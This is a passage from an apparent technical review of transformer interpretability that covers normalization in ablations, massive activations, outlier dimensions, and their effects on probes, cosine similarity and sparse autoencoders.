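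These results need not conflict with the finding that attribution patching does no better without normalization, because the two experiments measure different effects. Baroni and colleagues compared the gradient with the effect of changing one activation while everything downstream, including the normalization divisor, responded as usual. The circuit benchmark removes many components together. When most of the residual vector changes at once, the compensation that would follow from removing one component alone is a poor guide to what that component contributes.

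Whether freezing is acceptable therefore depends on what a researcher wants to know. It is the natural choice for dividing up an output the model has already produced, because the parts add up only when the divisor is frozen. As an estimate of what would happen without a component, it is reasonable when the component is small and doesn't point along the residual vector. The random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested fit this description, and freezing made no significant difference to the neurons' measured effect on the loss. Whole attention heads often write larger vectors that align with the rest of the residual vector, which may be why the error for them was so much greater. Freezing is also fairly safe in a study of which of two answers a model prefers, because the divisor scales both logits by the same factor and can't reverse their order.

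Freezing the normalization divisor removes the effect under study when the question is about confidence, entropy or calibration. Nanda wrote that freezing is sound if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, but left open whether models do. Confidence neurons show that they do, at least at the final normalization.

At that last step, a researcher can easily check how much freezing matters. Computing a component's direct effect takes one subtraction from the final residual vector and a second pass through the last normalization and the relevant columns of the output matrix, without rerunning the network. By the formula given earlier, the size of the error is that of $S/S'-1$ multiplied by the gap between the logit and the component's own attribution, so the error can be small even when the logit is large, as long as the divisor barely changes. Components in earlier layers have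 no such shortcut because their output passes through many divisions, and finding the true effect takes a full run for each component.

A more radical option is to train models that don't need the division. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that gradually turns the normalization layers inside the network into fixed linear maps, all on one schedule rather than layer by layer, and then folds them into the neighbouring weights. The method is mainly meant to make training stable and inference more efficient. By default it keeps the final normalization to control the scale of the output, so a model trained this way would still have the gap between direct logit attribution and direct effect. Removing the final normalization as well requires an extra training loss that keeps the residual vectors near a fixed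 size.

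## Massive activations

Normalization rescales each residual vector before it enters a block, so one token's vector can grow very large without giving the next block very large inputs. In most language models that researchers have examined, this happens at the first token, and two or three dimensions account for nearly all of the extra length. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of these large values and named them massive activations.

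### Size and location

An activation here is the value of a single dimension of the residual stream at a single token. Sun and colleagues (2024) count it as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer.

A short sentence in LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the absolute values of these four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The tenth largest was 46, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of the second layer and hardly change until layer 30 of 32.

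The number, size and position of massive activations vary across models. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they reach 7,100 and also occur at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop instead of the first token, but *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that they move to the start if the text begins with a BOS token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found none in Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B without BOS and none at all in one version of OLMo-2. It also found them at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B.

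Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. Using an earlier criterion, Sun and colleagues (2024) identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation.

### Zeroing and averaging

Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. To test whether the model depends on these values, Sun and colleagues (2024) overwrote the four massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better) on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Zeroing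 four median-sized activations did no harm.

The values therefore carry almost no information about the text, yet the model fails without them. They act like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

The result of an ablation therefore depends heavily on the replacement value. These four numbers appear irrelevant under mean ablation but among the most important in the network under zero ablation. The results differ because mean ablation measures only how much the model relies on a value's variation from text to text, while zero ablation also measures how much it relies on the value's usual level. The constant coordinate in a Tracr model can produce the same disagreement, but its value of 1 is too small to distort other measurements.

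Attribution patching is likely to miss the dependence as well. The gradient of a normalization layer is zero along the direction of the residual vector. At the first token in LLaMA2-7B, two massive activations make up more than 99.9% of the vector's squared length, so setting them to zero changes the vector almost entirely along its own direction. For any block that receives the vector through normalization, the gradient estimate would be close to zero, even though setting these activations to zero ruins the model.

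Owen and colleagues repeated the ablations on many more models. The table gives some of their WikiText perplexities for texts that start with BOS.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
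| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the values with their means was harmless in all of these models, which supports the view that they are constants. But the models differ widely in how much they depend on those constants. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be ruined by setting the values to zero, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the massive activations appear and disappear abruptly. The values in OPT-6.7B meet the definition but seem to do nothing, so an activation's size alone is not evidence that the model uses it.

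### How a massive activation forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations from start to finish in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, mainly in LLaMA2-7B. The process begins in an early feed-forward block, which they call a step-up block. In LLaMA2-7B, this block is in the second layer.

LLaMA models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which is slightly more complicated than the MLP described earlier. Each hidden unit $i$ reads the normalized input $h$ twice, with two weight vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies the results after passing the first through a function called SiLU. The output in dimension $k$ is

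$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $D$ is the matrix that maps the hidden units back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If $g_i\cdot h$ is large and positive, unit $i$ therefore contributes the product of two readings of the same vector, and doubling both readings quadruples its contribution.

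In a step-up block, $D$ contains unusually large entries connecting a few hidden units to the dimensions that become massive. For these units, $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in nearly the same direction. The sum then reduces approximately to a single square:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $s$ is a vector of length 1 that sets the trigger direction, $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification in dimension $k$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$. The last step holds because a normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ once the gain is folded into the weights. (The last line of the derivation in Sun and colleagues (2026) reads $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which drops the square.)

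The square explains why the block amplifies so few tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the squared cosine between $s$ and a random direction averages 1/4,096, so a typical random input produces an output of about $\lambda_k$. An input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 produces $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. Without the square, it would produce only $32\,\lambda_k$. All the massive dimensions have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

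After the step-up block, the values persist because layers only add to the residual stream, and later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in these dimensions. Near the end of the network, one or more step-down blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31. Direct logit attribution for the prediction at the first token would therefore give two huge contributions that nearly cancel, one from the step-up block and one from the step-down block.

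The first token triggers the process partly because it can attend only to itself. Each head therefore gives it a weight of 1, and the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, whereas at later positions the block's output also depends on the preceding text. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this multiplication moves the vector towards the trigger direction. When they put every vocabulary item in first position in seven LLaMA and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed since the start of training. Since different tokens still enter the fixed matrix as different vectors, training must also have shaped the early weights so that nearly all of these vectors end up near the trigger direction.

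Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way. In many attention heads in the early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves, which puts them in nearly the same situation as a first token.

### The gating channel and other versions of the mechanism

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a simpler trigger. In each of six models, a single dimension of the input to the step-up block largely controls whether massive activations appear. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is dimension 894. At the first token of one random sequence, its value after normalization was 8.8, while every other dimension was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, its value was between −0.8 and 1.0.

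To test the trigger, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared in the output when they put a vector's largest entry in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742. They also proved that as the value of any one input dimension grows in a fixed direction, a SwiGLU block's output approaches the square of that value times a fixed vector. For dimension 894, one hidden unit supplies almost all of that vector and writes mainly to the dimensions that become massive.

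Mao and colleagues present this as a correction to Sun and colleagues (2026), who assumed that SiLU leaves the first token's readings almost unchanged. Of the six models, only LLaMA-2-7B comes close to this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between the readings before and after SiLU is 0.23. The two accounts are still compatible in their main point. In both, the output grows with the square of the alignment, and a single input dimension is a special case of a trigger direction. SiLU can suppress most hidden units and the massive values will still appear, as long as it passes the few units that write them.

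An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the gating dimension is only part of the trigger. They overwrote its value at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Attention fell by about half at −7.5 and below but did not change at −2.5 and above, a range that includes the values found at ordinary tokens. The first token's other dimensions probably help distinguish it from other tokens.

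The normalization layer before the step-up block also contributes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the layer's gain enlarges the first token much more than other tokens, because the first token's large entries fall in dimensions with a high gain. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. This fits the formula above, in which the gain is part of the weights. After the step-up block, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction in every text and throughout the middle layers.

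Very few weights are responsible for the effect. Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights leading into five hidden units of one block in Llama-3.1-405B, about 0.00004% of its parameters, and perplexity rose from 1.41 to 1,786. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the weights into five units raised perplexity from 5.75 to 105. Keeping those weights and zeroing the ones into the block's thousands of other hidden units raised it only to 10.15.

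Some models don't form massive activations in one step. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B form them over several layers, while Gemma 7B starts with long vectors at every token and then shrinks all but the first.

### Growth during training

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied how massive activations develop during training. They trained small models and examined checkpoints of Pythia models.

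Which dimensions become massive depends on the random seed. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed have no dimension in common among their top three, so a list of massive dimensions from one training run can't be reused for another, even if the architecture and data are the same. The massive dimensions are settled early in each run. In the standard Pythia-410m, the final top three are already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

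The concentration in a few dimensions takes much longer. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the top three dimensions' share of the token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The smaller models of McClendon and colleagues, which had much less training, never reached this stage. In those models, no clear gap separated the massive values from the other large ones. A small testbed network trained by gradient descent could likewise contain a mild version of the structure, which a strict threshold would miss.

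The size of a massive activation depends on weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. According to McClendon and colleagues, training pushes the activation up until weight decay cancels the push. In their experiments, the peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling weight decay would roughly halve the peak. Their account explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline, when the relevant weights often keep growing while the activation shrinks.

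The ratio of the largest value to the median, which is part of the usual definition of a massive activation, can be misleading as the activation declines. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, this ratio kept rising, to about 400, while the massive activation shrank, because the median fell faster.

Training may favour such large values because they protect the first token from large updates by making its vector longer. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so it collects gradients from all of them, and normalization divides these gradients by the vector's length. When McClendon and colleagues removed single large dimensions, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the length of the whole vector, and removing the largest dimension had no special effect. This suggests that the vector's total length matters, but it doesn't explain why some of the early large dimensions survive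 and others collapse.

### Compression valleys and principal components

Massive activations also distort measures that treat a text's residual vectors as the rows of a matrix. One such measure is the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when most of the matrix's squared norm lies along a few directions. In many language models this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern called a compression valley. Researchers had interpreted this drop as a sign that models compress information there.

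Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector is enough to cause the drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most that any single direction can capture when all the vectors are projected onto it and the squares are added up. The direction of the first token captures all of $M$ and some fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, so

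$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

Its share of the total is then at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, this share is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, even if all the other tokens point in completely different directions.

In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's output at the BOS token. The massive activation did not form, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, where several layers contribute, removing one contribution weakened the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

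They also propose that the middle layers compress information, and note that linear classifiers trained on these layers often do best. The layers may compress information, but low entropy is poor evidence for it, because entropy barely reflects the other tokens when the first one dominates. Leaving the first token out of the matrix would be a fairer test.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, has the same weakness because its first component will point towards the massive activation. Subtracting the mean over tokens does not help, since it shortens a single extreme vector among $T$ tokens by only about $1/T$ of its length.

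### Averages that encode length

Researchers often average a text's residual vectors to get one vector for a probe. If only the first token has a massive activation in some dimension, the average in that dimension is roughly that activation divided by the number of tokens, $T$.

By rough arithmetic, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B contributes about $2{,}557/T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 128 for 20 tokens and 102 for 25. The difference of 26 is about 50 times the ordinary spread of values in a dimension (about 0.5). The massive activation itself varies by about 5.5% between texts, so this one dimension gives the length of a text to within roughly 5% or 6%.

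A probe can exploit this whenever length is related to the label. If the false statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the true ones, a probe for truth could score well by detecting length. The difference between the two groups' average vectors, which researchers also use to steer models, would contain the same signal. Standardizing each dimension shrinks the signal in absolute terms but doesn't remove it.

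A researcher can correct the average by leaving out the first token, whose vector carries little information about the text. In LLaMA2-7B, they would also have to leave out the first full stop or line break. This doesn't work for a word given to the model on its own, because the word is in the first position. Massive activations then dominate its vector, whatever the word means. Putting another token in front of the word avoids this.

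### Effects on sparse autoencoders

SAEs are vulnerable to massive activations because their training loss is a squared error. By rough arithmetic, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B give the first token a squared length of $2{,}557^2 + 1{,}507^2$, or about 8.8 million. An ordinary token with a spread of 0.5 in each of 4,096 dimensions has a squared length of about 1,000, so the other 4,095 tokens in a 4,096-token sequence add up to about 4.2 million. If an SAE outputs only zeros, about two thirds of its squared error therefore comes from the first token.

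The share is even larger in shorter sequences, at 89% for 1,024 tokens and over 98% for 128. This makes the fraction of variance explained, a common quality score for SAEs, easy to misread. An SAE that reproduced the first token's vector and output zeros everywhere else would score over 98% on 128-token sequences while explaining nothing about the text.

An SAE can learn the near-constant vector quickly, but some of the imbalance remains. The two dimensions have standard deviations of 141 and 83, so subtracting the average vector still leaves a squared error of about 27,000, as much as 26 ordinary tokens. Because the ratio between the dimensions is nearly fixed, a latent that scales both together could capture much of this variation. The SAE then uses a latent and part of its training on a quantity from which a researcher can learn nothing about the text.

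The simplest remedy is to leave the affected tokens out of training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, excludes activations from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It also divides all activations by one fixed number so that training settings carry over between layers. This scaling could not solve the problem alone, because it shrinks every token by the same factor and leaves the first token's share of the error unchanged. Dropping BOS probably works well for Gemma 2, whose massive activations appear only when BOS is present, but it would miss those at a full stop in LLaMA2-7B or an ordinary word in Gemma-3-4B.

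*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a norm filter that removes every training activation more than ten times as long as the median, wherever it occurs. In LLaMA2-7B, where an ordinary vector has a length of about 32, this filter would remove the vectors at both the first token (about 3,000) and the first full stop (about 930).

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the filtered SAEs had low error scores on tokens below the cutoff, between 0.13 and 0.34 in four models. On all tokens, the scores rose to 1.9 for Pythia-1.4B, 24 for Gemma-2-2B, 77 for GPT-2 and 253 for Qwen-2.5-7B. An SAE trained with a filter is usable only with the same filter in place, because its results on tokens above the cutoff are meaningless.

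Rescaling each token's activation separately keeps every token in the training data. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rescales GPT-2 Small's activations to length $\sqrt{768}$ before they enter the SAE. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does similar scaling and restores the original length after decoding. Rescaling initially gives every token equal weight in the loss, so the first of 1,024 tokens accounts for about 0.1% of the error instead of 89%.

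This scaling also resembles what the model's own normalization layers do, but it has two drawbacks. The SAE no longer captures the length of a token's activation vector, so a researcher has to store the length separately to recover the original vector. At a token with massive activations, rescaling also shrinks everything else. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's ordinary dimensions would fall to about 1% of their usual size relative to other tokens, too small for the SAE to learn to reconstruct them. The next block also receives them at that reduced size, so losing them matters little in the middle layers. It could matter more near the end of the network, where the massive activations cancel out and the ordinary dimensions become influential again.

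### What dropping tokens leaves out

Some of the tokens that SAE training omits carry useful information, especially in chat models, where special tokens mark the start and end of each turn. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how well SAEs reconstruct these special tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average squared error was about 37 for an SAE trained on ordinary text joined together and cut into blocks, about 2.8 for one trained on blocks of chat data, and 1.6 for one trained on chat data with each conversation run through the model separately.

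Li and colleagues attribute the errors to unrelated text within the same block, and did not look for massive activations. Switching to chat data brought most of the improvement, which suggests a simpler cause for most of the gap. Ordinary text contains few of these special tokens, so the first SAE had little chance to learn them. They also found that moderately strengthening latents connected with special tokens improved the model's answers, but strengthening them too much made the answers repetitive. An SAE can't learn such latents if it never trains on special tokens.

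The first token presents a different difficulty because its vector is nearly the same in every text. A researcher who tests an SAE by feeding its reconstructions back into the model has to keep the original vector at any token the SAE can't handle. The SAE then gets credit for the performance of a model that still uses massive activations its dictionary doesn't describe. The researcher could substitute a stored average instead, since replacing massive activations with their means does almost no harm. But the average wouldn't explain how later layers use this constant, and the SAE's latents still wouldn't capture the model's dependence on it.

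## Outlier dimensions and off-centre activations

A researcher can avoid most of the massive activations by leaving out a few tokens, but this doesn't work for outlier dimensions, which have unusually large values at many or all tokens. Sun and colleagues (2024) found the two structures in separate dimensions of the LLaMA2 models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences.

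The criterion comes from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), who were trying to run large language models with 8-bit arithmetic. Outlier dimensions make this difficult because a number format wide enough for the largest values is too coarse for the rest. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) had already described them in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) called these dimensions "rogue" and showed that they distort the usual measures of similarity between words.

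Definitions of outlier dimensions still vary. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines them as dimensions whose variance is at least five times the average over all dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as dimensions whose median value over many texts is among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer.

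These definitions can pick out different dimensions. A dimension that equals 50 at every token has a large mean and no variance, while one that equals 50 at half the tokens and −50 at the rest has a large variance and a mean of zero. The first moves all the activations off-centre and the second stretches them along one axis, so they cause different errors and need different corrections.

Defining outlier dimensions by variance can also include dimensions with massive activations. For example, a dimension that equals 2,557 at one token in 128 and zero elsewhere has a variance of about 51,000. Timkey and van Schijndel found that their rogue dimensions responded especially strongly to the first token or to full stops, so some of the early findings are probably about massive activations.

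### Why outlier dimensions form

Most of a transformer's architecture gives no special role to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating every residual vector and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, apart from small complications in the normalization layers. Something in training must therefore favour individual coordinates, and the leading candidate is Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

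Plain gradient descent changes all weights in proportion to their gradients, so a rotated copy of a model would learn the same way. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes this as an element-by-element operation. A rotated copy would have different individual gradients, so it would learn differently under Adam.

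Experiments support this account. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam computes its running averages. Models trained this way did not develop dimensions with large values at every token position. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, summarizes earlier comparisons in which training with Adam produced much heavier-tailed activations than plain gradient descent. It concludes that the extreme sizes are mostly artefacts of optimization and that models don't need them.

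Another explanation is based on word frequency. A few tokens, such as "the" and "and", make up a large share of any text, so a model can reduce its loss early in training by always giving them a high probability. Macocco and colleagues found that many models use outlier dimensions in the last layer to do this. They gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and measured how often each model's top prediction was the correct next token. They repeated the test with only the outlier dimensions set to zero, then with all the other dimensions set to zero. The table shows the results for six of the models.

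| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Outlier dimensions zeroed | Only outlier dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and "the" accounted for 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions. These dimensions raised the logit of "the" by about 5 even in contexts where the model predicted "States" instead, because the other 5,084 dimensions outweighed this increase.

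Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancelled out, and in StableLM-12B the outlier dimensions mattered for accuracy but did not favour frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues had earlier found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted frequent tokens more often after they removed extreme dimensions.

Macocco and colleagues describe the push as nearly constant. As with massive activations, setting these dimensions to their averages might therefore have done much less damage than setting them to zero.

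The two explanations are compatible. A constant push towards frequent tokens could point in any direction of the residual stream, and Adam could be why it ends up in a few coordinates. Pythia-12B's training history fits this view. At step 500, the model already predicted common words too often but had only one outlier dimension. It had 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000. Later in training, zeroing these dimensions began to reduce accuracy noticeably.

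### Cosine similarity

To judge whether a model represents two words as alike, researchers often compute the cosine similarity of their activation vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A single outlier dimension can determine most of the result.

Suppose the residual stream has 100 ordinary dimensions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one outlier dimension that equals 30 at every token. A typical vector then has a squared length of $30^2 + 100 = 1{,}000$. If the ordinary parts of two such vectors have cosine similarity $\rho$, the similarity of the whole vectors is

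$$\frac{900 + 100\rho}{1{,}000} = 0.9 + 0.1\rho$$

Two unrelated tokens score 0.9, and even two tokens whose ordinary parts are exact opposites score 0.8. A researcher could easily conclude that the model represents all words almost identically. The scores still rank the pairs correctly, because a pair with a higher $\rho$ gets a higher score.

The order also becomes unreliable if the outlier dimension varies. If it is 30 at half of the tokens and −30 at the others, two tokens with the same sign score $0.9 + 0.1\rho$ and two with opposite signs score $-0.9 + 0.1\rho$, so the sign of this one dimension affects the score more than the other 100 dimensions combined.

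Subtracting the mean solves the first problem but not the second. Standardizing solves both by also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

In the second case, the outlier dimension becomes 1 or −1, and the similarity becomes $(\pm 1 + 100\rho)/101$, which is almost exactly $\rho$.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured the distortion in four early language models: GPT-2, BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and XLNet. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed about 99%. They then removed the dimension that contributed most and recalculated the similarities. The new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's second-to-last layer, and less than 3% in XLNet's last layer.

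They also compared the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings from four standard datasets. Standardizing worked best of the corrections they tried and improved the match in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance.

Earlier studies had found that the final layers matched human judgements poorly, which suggested that information about word meaning fades towards the end of the network. After standardizing, the later layers did about as well as the middle ones, so the information was still there but the similarity measure had obscured it.

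The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. In a test of how models represent noun compounds, *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardizing. Most rank correlations were above 0.85, so standardizing usually changed the rankings little, but the correlation was only 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one set of English sentences.

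### Probes and the scale of each dimension

An off-centre mean is harmless to an ordinary linear probe because the probe's offset $c$ can compensate for it. The scale of each dimension matters more, since most probes penalise large weights to prevent overfitting.

Suppose two dimensions are equally informative but have standard deviations of 30 and 1. To raise its score by 2 for each standard deviation, a probe needs a weight of $2/30 \approx 0.067$ on the first dimension and 2 on the second. The common L2 penalty is proportional to the squared weight, which is 0.0044 for the first and 4 for the second, a ratio of 900. Training will therefore favour the outlier dimension even if the ordinary one is somewhat more informative. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which trains probes to detect hallucinations, standardizes activations for this reason.

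Without a penalty, standardizing makes less difference. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, point out that it can't change whether a linear boundary between two classes exists, but it can affect how well gradient descent finds that boundary. They standardized because the variances differed a lot between layers, which could have made comparisons across layers unreliable. They note that most earlier probing studies used raw activations.

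Some probes don't fit weights and instead use the difference between two classes' average activations as their direction. These are especially vulnerable because a dimension's scale enters twice, in the direction and in the activation being probed. In the example, the outlier dimension would again count 900 times as much as the ordinary one.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures how standardizing affects a probe of this kind, which tries to identify the answer a model conceals. For Gemma-3, standardizing raised the recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. However, *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports virtually identical performance with and without standardizing for its hidden-state classifiers. The benefit evidently depends on the model and the type of classifier, and a researcher can check for it by training the probe both ways.

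Standardizing adds almost no computation when the probe is run. *Grounding Probes* folds the division into the probe's weights after training, so reading an activation still takes a single dot product. However, standardizing gives every dimension the same variance, whether or not the dimension carries information. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.01, standardizing multiplies its fluctuations, which may be mostly noise, by 100. The means and standard deviations also depend on the text used to compute them, and a probe needs the same values when it is used on new text.

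### Deleting outlier dimensions

Deleting the outlier dimensions would be simpler than rescaling them, but the evidence that this is safe is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. However, Macocco and colleagues found large effects from ablations in several newer models, and Kovaleva and colleagues had already found that removing outlier dimensions hurt performance.

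Rudman and colleagues found that outlier dimensions can carry information about a task. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes/no language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then took the highest-variance dimension in each fine-tuned model and classified inputs by whether its value was above a threshold.

For GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews, the rule scored 91.7% and the full model 91.8%. The rule fell further behind the full model for BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). On one of the tasks, though, BERT's outlier dimension with the fifth-highest variance was almost as accurate as the full model.

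All of these results come from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have encoded the answer in dimensions that were already large, so the results don't show that outlier dimensions hold the same information before fine-tuning. But they show that deleting these dimensions as noise could delete the information a probe is meant to detect. Standardizing avoids this risk because the original activations can be recovered exactly from the means and standard deviations.

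### A constant shift in every latent

SAEs have a different problem with outlier dimensions, and here the mean matters most. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an off-centre mean can leave most of an SAE's latents dead before training begins. They measure how far off-centre the activations are by the offset severity

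$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ is now the vector of per-dimension standard deviations, not the SAE's nonlinear function.

At the start of training, the SAE's biases are zero and each latent $i$ has a random encoder direction $w_i$ of length 1. Its pre-activation, the value before the nonlinearity, is the dot product of $w_i$ with the activation $a$. It splits into two parts:

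$$w_i \cdot a = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (a-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the text. Suppose one dimension always equals 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of −10, while its signal has a standard deviation of about 1. Its pre-activation is practically never positive, so the latent practically never activates. With a weight of 0.01, the shift is 10 and the latent activates on practically every input.

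Simon and colleagues estimate how many latents start dead using the fact that the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.

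A latent with a ReLU is dead if its signal never outweighs its negative shift on any of $N$ test tokens. The largest of $N$ normally distributed values is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The latent is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

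$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

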